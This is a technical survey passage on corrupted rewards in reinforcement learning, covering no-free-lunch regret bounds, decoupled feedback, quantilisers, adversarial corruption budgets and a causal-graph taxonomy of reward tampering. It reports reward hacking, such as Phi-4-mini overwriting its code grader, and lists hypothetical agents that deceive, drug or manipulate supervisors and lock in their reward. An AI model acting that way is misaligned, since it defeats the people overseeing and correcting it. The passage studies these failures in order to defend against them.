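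"Corruption" has a second meaning in reinforcement-learning theory, closer to noise. In *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026), each reading has a fixed probability of being arbitrary. If that probability were small, most of the robot's readings in the shower would come from the true reward, and enough visits would expose the false ones, whereas in a CRMDP every visit gives the same false reading.

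### Every world has a mirror image

Everitt and colleagues represent the agent's ignorance of its world with a class $\mathcal M$ of CRMDPs, which contains every combination of a transition function, a true reward function and a corruption function from three given sets. The agent knows the class but not the member. Written out for such a class, with the world $\mu$ added to the notation for total true reward, worst-case regret is

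$$\mathrm{Reg}_t(\mathcal M,\pi)=\max_{\mu\in\mathcal M}\Big[\max_{\pi'}\dot G_t(\mu,\pi')-\dot G_t(\mu,\pi)\Big]$$

Their No Free Lunch theorem concerns a class with no restriction on the corruption. Let the possible rewards be evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and let the class contain all true reward functions and all corruption functions with those rewards. Then every policy $\pi$, from any starting state and over any number of steps, satisfies

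$$\mathrm{Reg}_t(\mathcal M,\pi)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\max_{\check\pi}\,\mathrm{Reg}_t(\mathcal M,\check\pi)$$

The proof pairs each world $\mu$ with a mirror image $\mu^-$, which has the same transitions but these rewards and this corruption:

$$\dot R^-(s)=1-\dot R(s),\qquad C^-_s(x)=C_s(1-x)$$

The even spacing guarantees that $1-\dot R(s)$ is also a possible reward, so the mirror image belongs to the class. The two changes cancel in the reading, since $C^-_s(1-\dot R(s))=C_s(\dot R(s))=\hat R(s)$. For the three rooms:

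| Room | True reward | True reward in the mirror image | Observed reward in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Hall | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Shower | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the other world, the shower's sensor is right and the sensors in the kitchen and the hall are wrong. The robot gets the same readings in both worlds, so any given policy takes it to the same rooms with the same probabilities in each.

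At each step the true rewards of the two worlds add up to 1. Over $t$ steps, therefore,

$$\dot G_t(\mu,\pi)+\dot G_t(\mu^-,\pi)=t$$

Let $G^{\max}$ and $G^{\min}$ be the largest and smallest totals that any policy can earn in $\mu$. The policy that earns least in $\mu$ earns most in the mirror image, namely $t-G^{\min}$. The regrets of $\pi$ are then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{in }\mu:&\quad G^{\max}-\dot G_t(\mu,\pi)\\
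\text{in }\mu^-:&\quad (t-G^{\min})-\big(t-\dot G_t(\mu,\pi)\big)=\dot G_t(\mu,\pi)-G^{\min}
\end{aligned}
$$

The two regrets add up to $G^{\max}-G^{\min}$ whatever the policy, so at least one of them is half of that or more. This difference is also the regret of the worst policy in $\mu$. If we choose the $\mu$ for which it is largest, it equals the worst-case regret of the worst policy over the whole class, which proves the theorem.

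In each of the three rooms, the regrets in the two worlds add up to 0.8 per step. A robot in the shower loses 0.8 in the first world and nothing in the mirror image, and a robot in the kitchen does the reverse. In the hall, the losses are 0.6 and 0.2. A robot that chooses between the kitchen and the shower by tossing a fair coin loses 0.4 on average in each world, and no policy has a smaller maximum regret across the two worlds.

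The theorem does not really depend on the observed rewards, because unrestricted corruption removes every link between them and the true reward. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) applies the theorem to a problem with no reward signal, in which a machine watches a person and tries to infer what the person wants. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable account of how the person plans, so the machine is in the same position as an agent facing arbitrary corruption, and the same lower bound on regret applies.

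Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, reach a similar result for language models with less uncertainty about the errors. They assume that the verifier never rejects a correct answer, so it can err only by accepting incorrect ones. Suppose two hypotheses agree with every verdict but disagree about whether some accepted answer is correct. Training runs identically under both, so the training record cannot distinguish them. A monitor that labels that answer as correct or incorrect from the record alone must be wrong with probability at least one half under one of the hypotheses. The argument relies on the record containing only what the verifier supplied, so it fails once a person checks some of the answers.

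### Half of the worst, or no better than random?

Everitt and colleagues prove that, without some assumption about the corruption, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. They summarise this as showing that "no agent can outperform a random agent", which is not quite what they prove, since random agents don't appear in the theorem.

The lower bound is sometimes attainable. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a related theorem about the proportion of attainable value that a policy loses, and illustrates it with two states, worth 1 and 0. An agent that doesn't know which is which can alternate between them and lose exactly half of the attainable value.

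With three rooms the robot cannot do that well. Under any policy, there is at least one room where the robot spends no more than a third of its time, and the unrestricted class contains a world with the same readings in which that room is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. Worst-case regret is therefore at least 2/3 per step. Choosing a room uniformly at random achieves 2/3, so the summary is right in this example, and no policy has lower worst-case regret than a random choice.

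The claim is wrong in general if a random agent is one that picks its actions uniformly at random. Suppose there are two rooms and ten buttons, one of which leads to the first room and nine to the second. A robot that presses buttons uniformly at random spends 90 percent of its time in the second room. If only the first room gives a reward, of 1 per step, the robot's regret is 0.9 per step. A robot that chooses between the rooms by tossing a fair coin has a worst-case regret of 0.5 per step.

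The summary does hold for averages. The true rewards in a world and its mirror image add up to $t$ for every policy, so anyone who considers the two equally likely will expect $t/2$ from any policy, whether careful, careless or random. The proof therefore supports a claim about people who consider each world exactly as likely as its mirror image. Few designers are in that position, because they usually have some reason to think that most of their sensors work.

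### Limited corruption and easy environments

Everitt and colleagues express this kind of knowledge as two assumptions. The first limits the corruption. Some states are safe, meaning that their readings are certain to be correct, as they might be in the laboratory that made the robot. The other states are risky, and at most $q$ of them are corrupt. If the kitchen and the hall are safe, the kitchen's reading of 0.8 is correct, so a robot that stays there loses at most 0.2 per step, even if the shower is worth 1.

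They considered assuming instead that the observed reward is always within some small $\varepsilon$ of the true reward, but rejected this because all their examples violate it. A corrupt state can have a very high observed reward and a true reward of zero. Mancuso and colleagues propose assuming that true reward changes gradually between neighbouring states, while corruption produces "spikes".

The second assumption makes the environment easy, in three ways:

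- The agent can get from any state to any other in a finite expected time, so there are no traps.
- In every state, some action keeps the agent there.
- For every $\delta$ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction $\delta$ of the risky states have a true reward below $\delta$.

The third condition requires plenty of good states. If the $n$ risky states are ranked from worst to best, the $k$-th must have a true reward of at least $k/n$, so ten states need true rewards of at least 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. This excludes a world where only one state has a true reward above 0 and its faulty sensor reads 0, because no agent could identify that state. It also excludes the three rooms if all of them are risky, because the worst would need a true reward of at least 1/3 and the shower's is 0.

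Everitt and colleagues assume that an agent can stay wherever it chooses, though they admit this is rarely true outside toy problems. They make the assumption partly to strengthen a negative result, since an agent's failure in an easy environment can't be blamed on the environment's difficulty.

### An agent that treats reward as evidence

The robot in the shower seems to fail because it wants a high reading. A better agent might want true reward and treat the reading only as evidence about it. Everitt and colleagues compare two ideal Bayesian agents, both of which start with a probability $b(\mu)>0$ for every world in the class. The "RL agent" maximises expected observed reward, and the "CR agent" (for corrupt reward) maximises expected true reward:

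$$\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}=\arg\max_\pi\sum_{\mu}b(\mu)\,\hat G_t(\mu,\pi),\qquad \pi^{\mathrm{CR}}=\arg\max_\pi\sum_{\mu}b(\mu)\,\dot G_t(\mu,\pi)$$

A CR agent that thinks the shower's reading is probably false will stay out of the shower. Yet Everitt and colleagues prove that for any number $n\ge 2$ of risky states, some class satisfies both assumptions and still gives both agents a worst-case regret per step that tends to $1-1/n$ over time. (The conference version has the number of all states in place of $n$, but the construction in the longer version uses only the risky ones.)

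The following construction with ten rooms gives a regret of 0.9. The robot can reach any room from anywhere by pressing that room's button. Every room has a true reward between 0.1 and 1, in steps of 0.1, and at most two sensors are wrong. Suppose the readings in rooms 1 to 10 are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. After visiting each room once, the CR agent learns nothing more, because further visits only repeat the readings. It calculates the expected true reward of each room and stays in the room where this is highest, say room 10.

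The same ten readings also fit a world in which room 10 is really worth 0.1 and room 1 is really worth 1, while the other eight sensors are correct. Only two sensors are wrong, and the true rewards are still 0.1 to 1 in a different order, so this world satisfies both assumptions and belongs to the class. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it settles in room 10 and earns 0.1 per step when it could have earned 1.

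Making the agent more suspicious of high rewards doesn't help. Suppose its prior leads it to suspect that a reading of 1 is false, so it prefers room 9. The class also contains a world in which rooms 9 and 1 are faulty, with true rewards of 0.1 and 1 respectively. If the agent instead preferred room 1, that room's low reading could be correct. Whichever room the prior leads the agent to trust, some world in the class makes that room the worst one.

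The proof requires that, in at least one world, a single state has a strictly higher expected true reward than all the others after the agent has seen every state. Everitt and colleagues say that almost all priors meet this condition, meaning that the exceptions have measure zero whenever the class is nontrivial. The exceptions are highly uniform priors, which leave states tied for the highest expected true reward, so the construction has no single state to target. The proof for the RL agent doesn't need this condition, because its construction gives exactly one room a reading of 1.

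The number of faults hardly matters, since even with a thousand rooms, two faulty sensors are enough to produce a regret of 0.999. Gupta and Joshi cite this result to support their main finding that the structure of a verifier's errors affects the outcome of training more than their rate does.

A robot that picks a room at random and stays there does better than either agent here. The ten true rewards average at least 0.55, so its regret is at most 0.45 per step. Quantilisation refines this idea by picking at random among the states with high readings.

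That comparison is a little unfair to the CR agent, which by definition maximises expected true reward under its own prior. If after its tour it gives the world with rooms 10 and 1 swapped a probability of 0.001, and otherwise trusts the readings, it expects to lose only 0.0009 per step by staying in room 10. But it has no protection if that unlikely world is the actual one. Everitt and colleagues defend worst-case analysis by pointing out that, in their examples, the corrupt states are exactly the ones the agent prefers, which would be a strange coincidence if faults occurred at random. This argument is convincing for the RL agent, because an agent that looks for high readings will find the sensors that read too high. It is less convincing for the CR agent, whose favourite reading depends on its prior, because a short circuit is no more likely to occur in the room that the prior favours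 than in any other.

### Cases outside the model

Everitt and colleagues leave several cases open, including hidden or falsified states. The robot in a CRMDP may be wrong about the shower's true reward, but it always knows that it is in the shower. The Q-learning model with random corruption allows false state signals, since each report of the next state has some probability of being arbitrary. Neither model covers systematic errors about the state, such as a camera that shows the kitchen whenever the robot is in the shower.

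Many of the arguments rely on the agent being able to visit every state, as the CR agent does on its tour. With infinitely many states, the agent would have to judge most of them from the ones it has visited, and a false reading in one state could then mislead it about many others.

The model also assumes that the corruption function never changes, so a state always gives the same observed reward. Some cases that seem to violate this assumption still fit it. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model verifier, working without an answer key, that rejected 68 percent of wrong answers from weak models but only 17 percent from strong ones. If a given answer always gets the same verdict, the corruption function is constant and the stronger models are visiting different states. Seizing the reward channel can also fit, if a robot with its casing open counts as being in a different state from one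 with its casing closed.

This stops working when the agent can rewrite the evaluation in ways that nobody listed in advance. In one experiment in the survey, the model Phi-4-mini could overwrite the program that judged its code. It ended up exploiting this in 99.9 percent of its attempts and solved 1.2 percent of the problems.

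## Conditions under which an agent can cope with corrupted rewards

The Bayesian agents in the ten rooms failed because they lacked evidence. The robot learns a room's reward only while it stands in that room, so nothing it sees elsewhere can contradict a faulty sensor there. Everitt and colleagues propose letting the agent learn about a state's reward from other states. For agents without such information, they propose making the pursuit of high readings less single-minded.

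### Feedback about other states

With decoupled feedback, an agent in state $s$ receives a pair $\langle s',\hat R_s(s')\rangle$, where $s'$ is a randomly drawn state and $\hat R_s(s')$ is the reading of its reward received in $s$. The reading is blank, written #, if $s$ offers no information about $s'$. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which every reading is blank except the one about the agent's current state.

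The 2017 paper's example has two states, possible rewards of 0 and 1, and an agent that knows at most one state is corrupt. A state now counts as corrupt if the readings the agent gets there may be wrong, whichever state they are about.

| Feedback | Readings in state 1 | Readings in state 2 | Possible true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary | (0, #) | (#, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |

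With decoupled feedback, the agent can conclude that the true rewards are (0, 1), because any other answer would make the readings wrong in both states, which it knows to be impossible. With ordinary feedback, the true rewards could also be (0, 0) if state 2 is faulty or (1, 1) if state 1 is faulty, so the agent can rule out only (1, 0).

The agent with decoupled feedback also depends partly on luck, since its two sets of readings happen to agree. If it had read (0, 1) in one state and (0, 0) in the other, it could not have told which was right. It can settle every disagreement only if the correct readings outnumber the false ones.

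Everitt and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Suppose the agent can get from any state to any other, at most $q$ states are corrupt, and $S^{\text{obs}}_{s'}$ is the set of states that offer a reading of $s'$. Some policy learns the whole true reward function in a finite expected time if, for every state $s'$, at least one of these holds:

- $S^{\text{obs}}_{s'}$ contains a safe state
- $|S^{\text{obs}}_{s'}|>2q$

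In the first case the agent uses the safe state's reading, and in the second it takes a majority vote. The vote is correct because at most $q$ of the readings are wrong, so more than $q$ are right, and the right ones all equal $\dot R(s')$. The agent therefore only has to collect every available reading of every state, which a random walk eventually does.

For the robot with the three rooms and one possible fault, three readings of each room's reward, one taken from each room, are enough to find the true value. If the water garbles everything the robot hears in the shower, it may hear there that showering is worth 1. It hears 0 in the kitchen and the hall, so the majority vote gives the correct value, 0.

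A finite expected time can still be very long. The proof bounds it by $4D|A|^{2D}|S|^3$, where $D$ is the expected number of steps between the two states that are farthest apart, taking the quickest route. For three rooms and three buttons, each leading to a different room, the bound is 972 steps, although a random walk needs only about 25 on average. For a five-by-five grid with four moves, the bound is about $2\times10^{15}$ steps.

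Once the agent has learned the true rewards, the problem is an ordinary MDP, for which known algorithms have regret that grows roughly with $\sqrt t$. A policy that explores first and then runs such an algorithm has a regret per step that tends to zero. The same holds for the CR agent, which maximises expected true reward. The CR agent gives every world a positive probability, so if its regret grew in proportion to $t$ in some world, its expected regret over all worlds would eventually exceed that of the explore-first policy. But no policy has a lower expected regret than the CR agent. The CR agent therefore succeeds here using the same reasoning that failed in the ten rooms, because it has better data.

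### Watching people, reading stories and asking

In ordinary reinforcement learning, readings of a state come only from that state, so the theorem applies only if every state is safe or no state is corrupt.

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the agent watches a person who knows the true reward and infers it from the person's actions. Some researchers had argued that such an agent is immune to corruption, since it uses what it sees only as evidence and gains nothing by falsifying it. Everitt and colleagues answer with a counterexample. There are two states, and whenever the agent lets the person act in the second one, it sees the person try to stay there. Half the time they end up in the first state anyway. Two explanations fit:

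- The person prefers the second state and tries to stay, but succeeds only half the time.
- The person prefers the first state and tries to leave, which works half the time, and the agent misperceives the attempt because the second state is corrupt.

No observation can distinguish the two explanations, because the person's actions in the first state make no difference and so carry no information. An agent that considers faults unlikely will believe the first explanation and settle in the second state. If the second explanation is true, the agent's regret is as large as possible. The example is somewhat contrived, and Everitt and colleagues concede that CIRL agents may be less vulnerable than ordinary ones.

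Two other sources of feedback work better. An agent can learn values from stories, which can describe any state and may be available in many places, so the majority vote is realistic. A person can also occasionally carefully evaluate a situation while the agent is back in the laboratory, which is a safe state. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower has any value.

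These conclusions assume that the fault lies in the state where the agent receives the information, as with a wet sensor. A supervisor who is wrong about showers gives the same wrong answer in every room, so a majority vote confirms the error. Decoupled feedback deals with bad channels, but much of what people call misspecification is bad information sent over a good channel. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that biased stories and mistaken evaluations need different assumptions, and that the No Free Lunch theorem still applies without a limit on corruption.

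### Choosing at random among good options

An agent with only ordinary feedback can still avoid relying entirely on a single reward reading. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisation for this purpose at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI safety. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises a version in which the agent starts from a distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from, say, the top 10 percent.

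Everitt and colleagues adapt this to CRMDPs. Their quantiliser visits every state, picks one uniformly at random from the set $S^\delta$ of states whose reading is at least $\delta$, and stays there. At most $q$ states in this set are corrupt, and at worst these are worth 0. The others are worth at least $\delta$, so

$$\text{expected true reward per step}\;\ge\;\delta\left(1-\frac{q}{|S^\delta|}\right)$$

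Now suppose that the environment is easy in the earlier sense and that all $|S|$ states are risky. At least $(1-\delta)|S|$ of them then have a true reward of $\delta$ or more. Putting this number in place of $|S^\delta|$, and using the fact that no policy can earn more than 1 per step, gives

$$\text{regret per step}\;\le\;1-\delta\left(1-\frac{q}{(1-\delta)|S|}\right)$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $\delta=1-\sqrt{q/|S|}$, where it equals

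$$1-\left(1-\sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2$$

If at most 0.1 percent of the states are corrupt, regret is at most about 0.06 per step. (The published proof overlooks that a corrupt state can hide a high true reward behind a low reading, which makes $S^\delta$ smaller. The bound survives, because a corrupt state that hides a good reward can't also add a bad state to the set.)

The bound is weak when faults are common. In the ten rooms with two faulty sensors, the best threshold is about 0.55, and the bound guarantees a regret of at most 0.69. The quantiliser does better than this because, with readings of 0.1 to 1, it picks one of rooms 6 to 10 at random. In the worst world that fits the readings, room 10 is really worth 0.1 and room 1 is worth 1, so the quantiliser's average reward is 0.62 and its regret is 0.38. In the same world, the regret is 0.45 for a room picked blindly and 0.9 for the CR agent.

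Many practical algorithms already randomise their actions. An ε-greedy agent usually takes the action that looks best and occasionally a random one, and a softmax agent takes actions more often the better they look. Neither has the quantiliser's guarantee, because they randomise over actions rather than states. For example, an agent might have a hundred buttons that lead to two rooms. One button leads to a room where the observed reward of 0.99 is correct, and the other 99 lead to a room where the observed reward is 1 but the true reward is 0. The 99 buttons look slightly better, and a random press almost always hits one of them, so both agents spend nearly all their time in the worthless room and have a regret close to 0.99. A quantiliser with a threshold of one half gives each room an equal chance, so its regret is about 0.5.

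Most tasks do not allow an agent to collect reward by standing still, so Everitt and colleagues also define a quantiliser that chooses among policies. The high-scoring policies may all be different routes to the same corrupt state, so the definition requires the candidate policies to draw their reward from separate sets of states. The first of the bounds above still holds, but an agent that spends much of its time travelling can meet this requirement only with a $\delta$ close to 0, so the guarantee is weak. Everitt and colleagues say this agent needs too much data and computation for practical use. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends Taylor's idea to sequences of choices in a different way and gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

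Everitt and colleagues speculate that a quantiliser would work well for the CoastRunners boat, because a threshold about 20 percent below the top score would include a wide range of winning policies.

### Quantilisers in practice

Everitt and colleagues tested the simple quantiliser on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each, and the empty tiles were worth 0.1 each. Each agent had 100 runs of a million steps. The table gives the average true reward, and its last row gives the reward a quantiliser should earn, calculated from its definition.

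| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (ε-greedy) | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantiliser, threshold 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantiliser, threshold 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantiliser, threshold 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |
| Quantiliser as defined | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action in each state, got stuck on the corrupt tile. With four goal tiles, it averaged 0.92 in observed reward but 0.009 in true reward. The quantiliser with a threshold of 0.8 had almost the same observed reward but a true reward of 0.77. Individual runs varied a lot because each ended up either on a good tile or on the corrupt one.

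With one goal tile, only the goal and the corrupt tile have readings above 0.2, so the threshold should make no difference, and the quantiliser should pick the goal in half the runs. But at a threshold of 0.8 it averaged 0.049, about nine standard errors below the expected 0.45, which is too far below to be chance. The program apparently departed from the definition in some way, and Everitt and colleagues don't say how.

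Even where the results match expectations, a test this small mostly confirms the arithmetic, because the experimenters made good tiles outnumber the corrupt one by four to one. Quantilisation's usefulness in a real task depends on whether good options outnumber corrupt ones, which a grid test can't determine.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilisation on harder tasks, with human demonstrations as the starting distribution. Under Taylor's guarantee, a quantiliser that picks from the top fraction $p$ takes no action more than $1/p$ times as often as the demonstrators do. If their behaviour causes an average harm of $k$ that the proxy reward misses, the quantiliser causes at most $k/p$. For example, if demonstrators cause a disaster once in a million tries, an agent that picks from their top tenth causes it at most once in 100,000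 tries. The factor of $1/p$ applies to a single choice, and it can multiply if the agent quantilises again at every step. MIRI's summary lists repeated games among the weaknesses of quantilisation.

Carey proves that quantilisation has the best guarantee only if there is a limit to how far the proxy can understate true performance. If the limit is instead on how far the proxy can overstate true performance, pure imitation or pure optimisation has the better guarantee. With no limit either way, only imitation has any guarantee.

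In his three simulated tasks (a car on a hill, a hopping robot and video pinball), the agents that optimised the proxy all gamed it, and the quantilisers did better. One quantiliser also clearly outperformed imitation on the hopping robot, by picking from the top 1 percent of demonstrations, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. The guarantee applied only to pinball. These results are fairly weak evidence that a designer who already has good demonstrations should add a proxy reward.

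### Faults that stand out from their neighbours

A person who saw the robot's readings might suspect the shower simply because its reading is so unlike those of similar rooms. Mancuso and colleagues make this suspicion precise. They assume a distance $d(x,y)$ between states such that true rewards never differ by more than the distance:

$$|\dot R(x)-\dot R(y)|\le d(x,y)$$

Two states are in violation if their readings differ by more than the allowed amount. The corruption is "spiky" if every corrupt state has more violations with the correct states than any correct state has in total. An alternative version adds up the sizes of the violations instead of counting them. The algorithm ranks states by their number of violations and marks them as corrupt from the top down, stopping at the first state that has no violation with any unmarked state. Under the assumptions, it marks every corrupt state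 and no correct ones.

With only these three rooms, the robot can't tell whether the shower's reading is too high or the hall's is too low. Let the distance between two rooms be the difference between their true rewards, so that the hall is 0.2 from the shower. Their readings differ by 0.8, which is a violation because it exceeds that distance. The violation counts equally against both rooms, and the kitchen has no violation with either. Adding a fourth room, such as a landing with a correct reading of 0.1, breaks the tie, because the shower then has two violations and the hall and the landing have one each.

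The agent then replaces the observed reward of each corrupt state $x$ with the lowest true reward consistent with its correct neighbours $y$, $\max_y\,[\dot R(y)-d(x,y)]$, which is 0 for the shower. If some optimal policy avoids all corrupt states, then every policy that is optimal under the replaced rewards is truly optimal. This is because the replacement doesn't change the value of the policy that avoids corrupt states, and it can't raise the value of any other policy above its true value.

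In two small gridworlds, an agent that learned from the corrupted rewards alone earned a true return of 48 out of a possible 64. With the detection algorithm, the agent earned 64 in both worlds, but it needed about twice as many episodes as an agent that saw the true rewards. In one of the worlds, it found the best route even though that route passed through corrupt tiles, which violates the condition for optimality.

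Unlike decoupled feedback, this method needs no second source of information about rewards, but the distance it uses is itself information about rewards. It worked in the four rooms because the distances came directly from the true rewards. Designers would have to supply the distances in advance or learn them, and Mancuso and colleagues leave learning them to future work. The method would also miss a fault that raises the readings gradually across a whole region.

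### An adversary with a budget

A separate and much larger literature also uses the words "corrupted rewards" but limits the corruption differently. Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, divide learning into episodes and let an adversary choose the rewards and the transitions in some of them. Their motivating cases include click fraud in online advertising and patients who don't follow their prescriptions. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use a finer measure. In round $k$ the adversary causes an amount of corruption $c_k$, which is at least as large as the biggest change in the expected reward of any policy. The total over $t$ rounds is the budget

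$$C=\sum_{k=1}^{t}c_k$$

This $C$ is a number, unlike the corruption function of a CRMDP. Regret still compares the agent with the best policy under the uncorrupted rewards.

Wei and colleagues achieve a regret of $\sqrt t+C$, ignoring constants and logarithms, in MDPs with finitely many states, even when the agent doesn't know the budget $C$. They run several learning algorithms side by side, each designed for a different guess at $C$, and a supervising procedure switches between them based on their performance. No algorithm can improve on the $C$ term in the worst case, because while the budget lasts, the adversary can make two different worlds look alike, as in the mirror-image argument, and the agent must do badly in one of them.

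For 10,000 rounds and a corruption budget $C$ of 200, the formula gives 300, or 3 percent of the most the agent could lose. The earlier bound of Lykouris and colleagues contains a $C^2$ term, which is 40,000 here. It guarantees nothing in this case because the agent could lose at most 10,000.

These results don't help the robot in the shower, because its sensor is wrong there by 1 in every round and the measure counts that error whether or not the robot goes in. The budget therefore equals the number of rounds, and a regret of $\sqrt t+t$ is no guarantee. A CRMDP limits how many states are corrupt but lets the fault last forever, which suits a broken sensor or a badly written reward. For fraud and sabotage, a budget is more suitable. It lets the adversary corrupt the reward in any state, but only for a limited time, so uncorrupted data eventually outweighs corrupted data.

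The 2026 results mostly sharpen the bounds or extend them to new settings. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) studies bandits, which are problems with a single state, and allows the uncorrupted rewards to change from round to round. The adversary sees the agent's action and its true reward before choosing the corruption. An earlier bound for this setting exceeded the best possible rate by a factor of $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of features that describe an action. The new bound nearly matches that rate if the agent knows the corruption budget.

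For MDPs with unknown transitions, *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) proves a regret bound of order $U+\sqrt{UC}$, plus a smaller term. $U$ grows only with $\log^2 t$ but becomes large if the best action is barely better than the next. This bound should not be compared directly with bounds that are linear in $C$, because the two kinds can use different definitions of regret. Wei and colleagues point out that an older bound of the same form as $U+\sqrt{UC}$ relied on a different definition from theirs, and under their own definition they list it with a term linear in $C$.

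Other work applies the idea to human feedback. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) limits the corruption to a fraction of a fixed dataset. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), a person labels each of the agent's attempts, and an adversary who sees the correct label may flip at most $C$ labels. This is a reasonable model of a few malicious raters. Raters who all fall for the same kind of wrong answer are closer to the broken shower. They will mislabel that answer for as long as the agent keeps producing it, so their errors will eventually exceed any fixed limit.

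## Where in the agent's loop corruption can occur

A CRMDP gives the reading in each state but not the mechanism behind it. Everitt and Hutter supply the mechanism in their 2018 report by drawing the agent's loop as a causal graph. Each node is a variable or a function, and an arrow between two nodes means that the first directly influences the second. Leaving out chance, the equations for an agent with a programmed reward are

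$$s_t=f(s_{t-1},a_t),\qquad o_t=O_t(s_t),\qquad r_t=\tilde R_t(o_t)$$

The action $a_t$ changes the state of the world $s_t$, the observation function $O_t$ turns the state into an observation $o_t$, and the reward function $\tilde R_t$ turns the observation into the reward signal $r_t$. The reward function scores observations because it has no direct access to the world.

The designers want the agent to affect its reward only by changing the state. But the sensors, the program that computes the reward and the memory that stores it are physical objects that a capable agent might reach. Everitt and Hutter therefore add arrows in their diagram from the action to the observation, the reward function and the reward signal.

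Suppose the robot with the three rooms has a camera that identifies the room and a program that assigns the reward. If a typing error makes the program assign 1 to the shower, the fault is in $\tilde R_t$. If the robot opens its casing and fixes the reading at 1, it changes $r_t$ without changing the program. If it tapes a photograph of the kitchen over its lens and stands in the shower, it changes $o_t$, and a correct program assigns it 0.8. A CRMDP represents only the readings, 1, 1 and 0.8, while the graph also shows which part needs repair.

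### Two questions for every node

Everitt and Hutter propose drawing every relationship that the agent or anything else could change, and then asking two questions about each node:

- Could it be wrong or misleading as it stands? A function may contain a mistake or be easy to fool, and a signal may give a false impression.
- Could the agent's actions, or some other cause, change it inappropriately?

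A yes to the first question indicates misspecification or misleading information, and a yes to the second indicates corruption. Corruption here has a narrower meaning than in a CRMDP, where it includes any difference between observed and true reward.

The second question covers accidents. Water can leak into the robot's sensor and change the reward signal, or the robot can change it by walking into the shower without knowing anything about short circuits. Whether the robot has tampered with its reward depends on how the analyst interprets the word "inappropriately" in the test. The method also assumes that the agent and its designers agree on what counts as a time step, an action and an observation.

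### Three ways to supply the reward

In the first arrangement, the designers write the reward function by hand or learn it from demonstrations before the agent starts, and they never update it. Everitt and Hutter expect it to be imperfect because people don't fully know what they want and can't put everything they do know into a program.

In the second case, a person gives the rewards directly, for instance with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on a remote control. The person replaces the reward function, so the reward depends on what the person sees. The agent may therefore gain by deceiving the person, but it gains nothing by blinding its own camera.

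The third arrangement adds a reward model, a program that continually uses data such as demonstrations or stated preferences to learn what people want. The model scores the agent's observations. This graph contains the person, the person's observations, the training data, the reward model, the agent's observations and the reward signal. If the data are plain numbers and the model passes them on unchanged, this arrangement reduces to the second.

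The examples below are all from Everitt and Hutter, who mark each as real or hypothetical.

| Fault | Fixed reward function | Person gives rewards | Reward model keeps learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward signal changed | A system-administration program edits the variable that holds its reward (hypothetical) | A robot bangs the reward button on its head against a wall (hypothetical) | An agent bypasses the learned model and sets its reward to the maximum (hypothetical) |
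| Source of the reward wrong | A game-playing agent dies at the end of level one to avoid the harder level two (real) | An owner gives high rewards under threat (hypothetical) | The model has too few parameters to represent what people want (hypothetical) |
| Source of the reward changed | An agent writes its own software update, with maximum reward for everything (hypothetical) | An agent gives its supervisor a drug that makes people approve of anything (hypothetical) | An agent installs a model that always outputs the maximum (hypothetical) |
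| Observations misleading | A cleaning robot looks only at clean parts of the room (hypothetical) | A robot hand is placed so that it seems to hold an object (real) | An agent gets its supervisor to paint on a smile, which the model takes for happiness (hypothetical) |
| Observations changed | A surveillance agent blacks out its cameras (hypothetical) | An agent plants flattering stories in its supervisor's news feed (hypothetical) | An agent builds a delusion box around itself (hypothetical) |
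| Training data misleading | No such node | No such node | An agent asks its supervisor a leading question (hypothetical) |
| Training data changed | No such node | No such node | An AI that runs a city submits votes in favour of its own actions (hypothetical) |

In both real cases in the table, the agent left its reward process intact. Everitt and Hutter's only real examples of corruption involved brains, such as those of the rats with electrodes. Since then, the language model Phi-4-mini has changed the source of its reward by overwriting the program that judged its code.

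The nodes also differ in how long a change lasts. Corrupting the reward signal affects one step, so the agent has to keep doing it, while a new reward function can keep producing high reward indefinitely. The system-administration program makes its change last by encrypting the whole computer with its own key, so that nobody can lower the variable.

### Five arguable cases

One way to distinguish corruption from misspecification is to ask whether the agent's exploit would still work if its actions could not change any function in the loop.

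The surveillance agent earns a reward for less crime by short-circuiting its cameras, a trick that would fail if its observations were accurate. The trick also depends on a reward function that gives as much reward for a black screen as for a quiet street. The designers could protect the cameras or stop rewarding black screens, though an agent that can alter its cameras might then feed an old recording of a quiet street to the reward function. This case can reasonably be called both observation corruption and reward misspecification.

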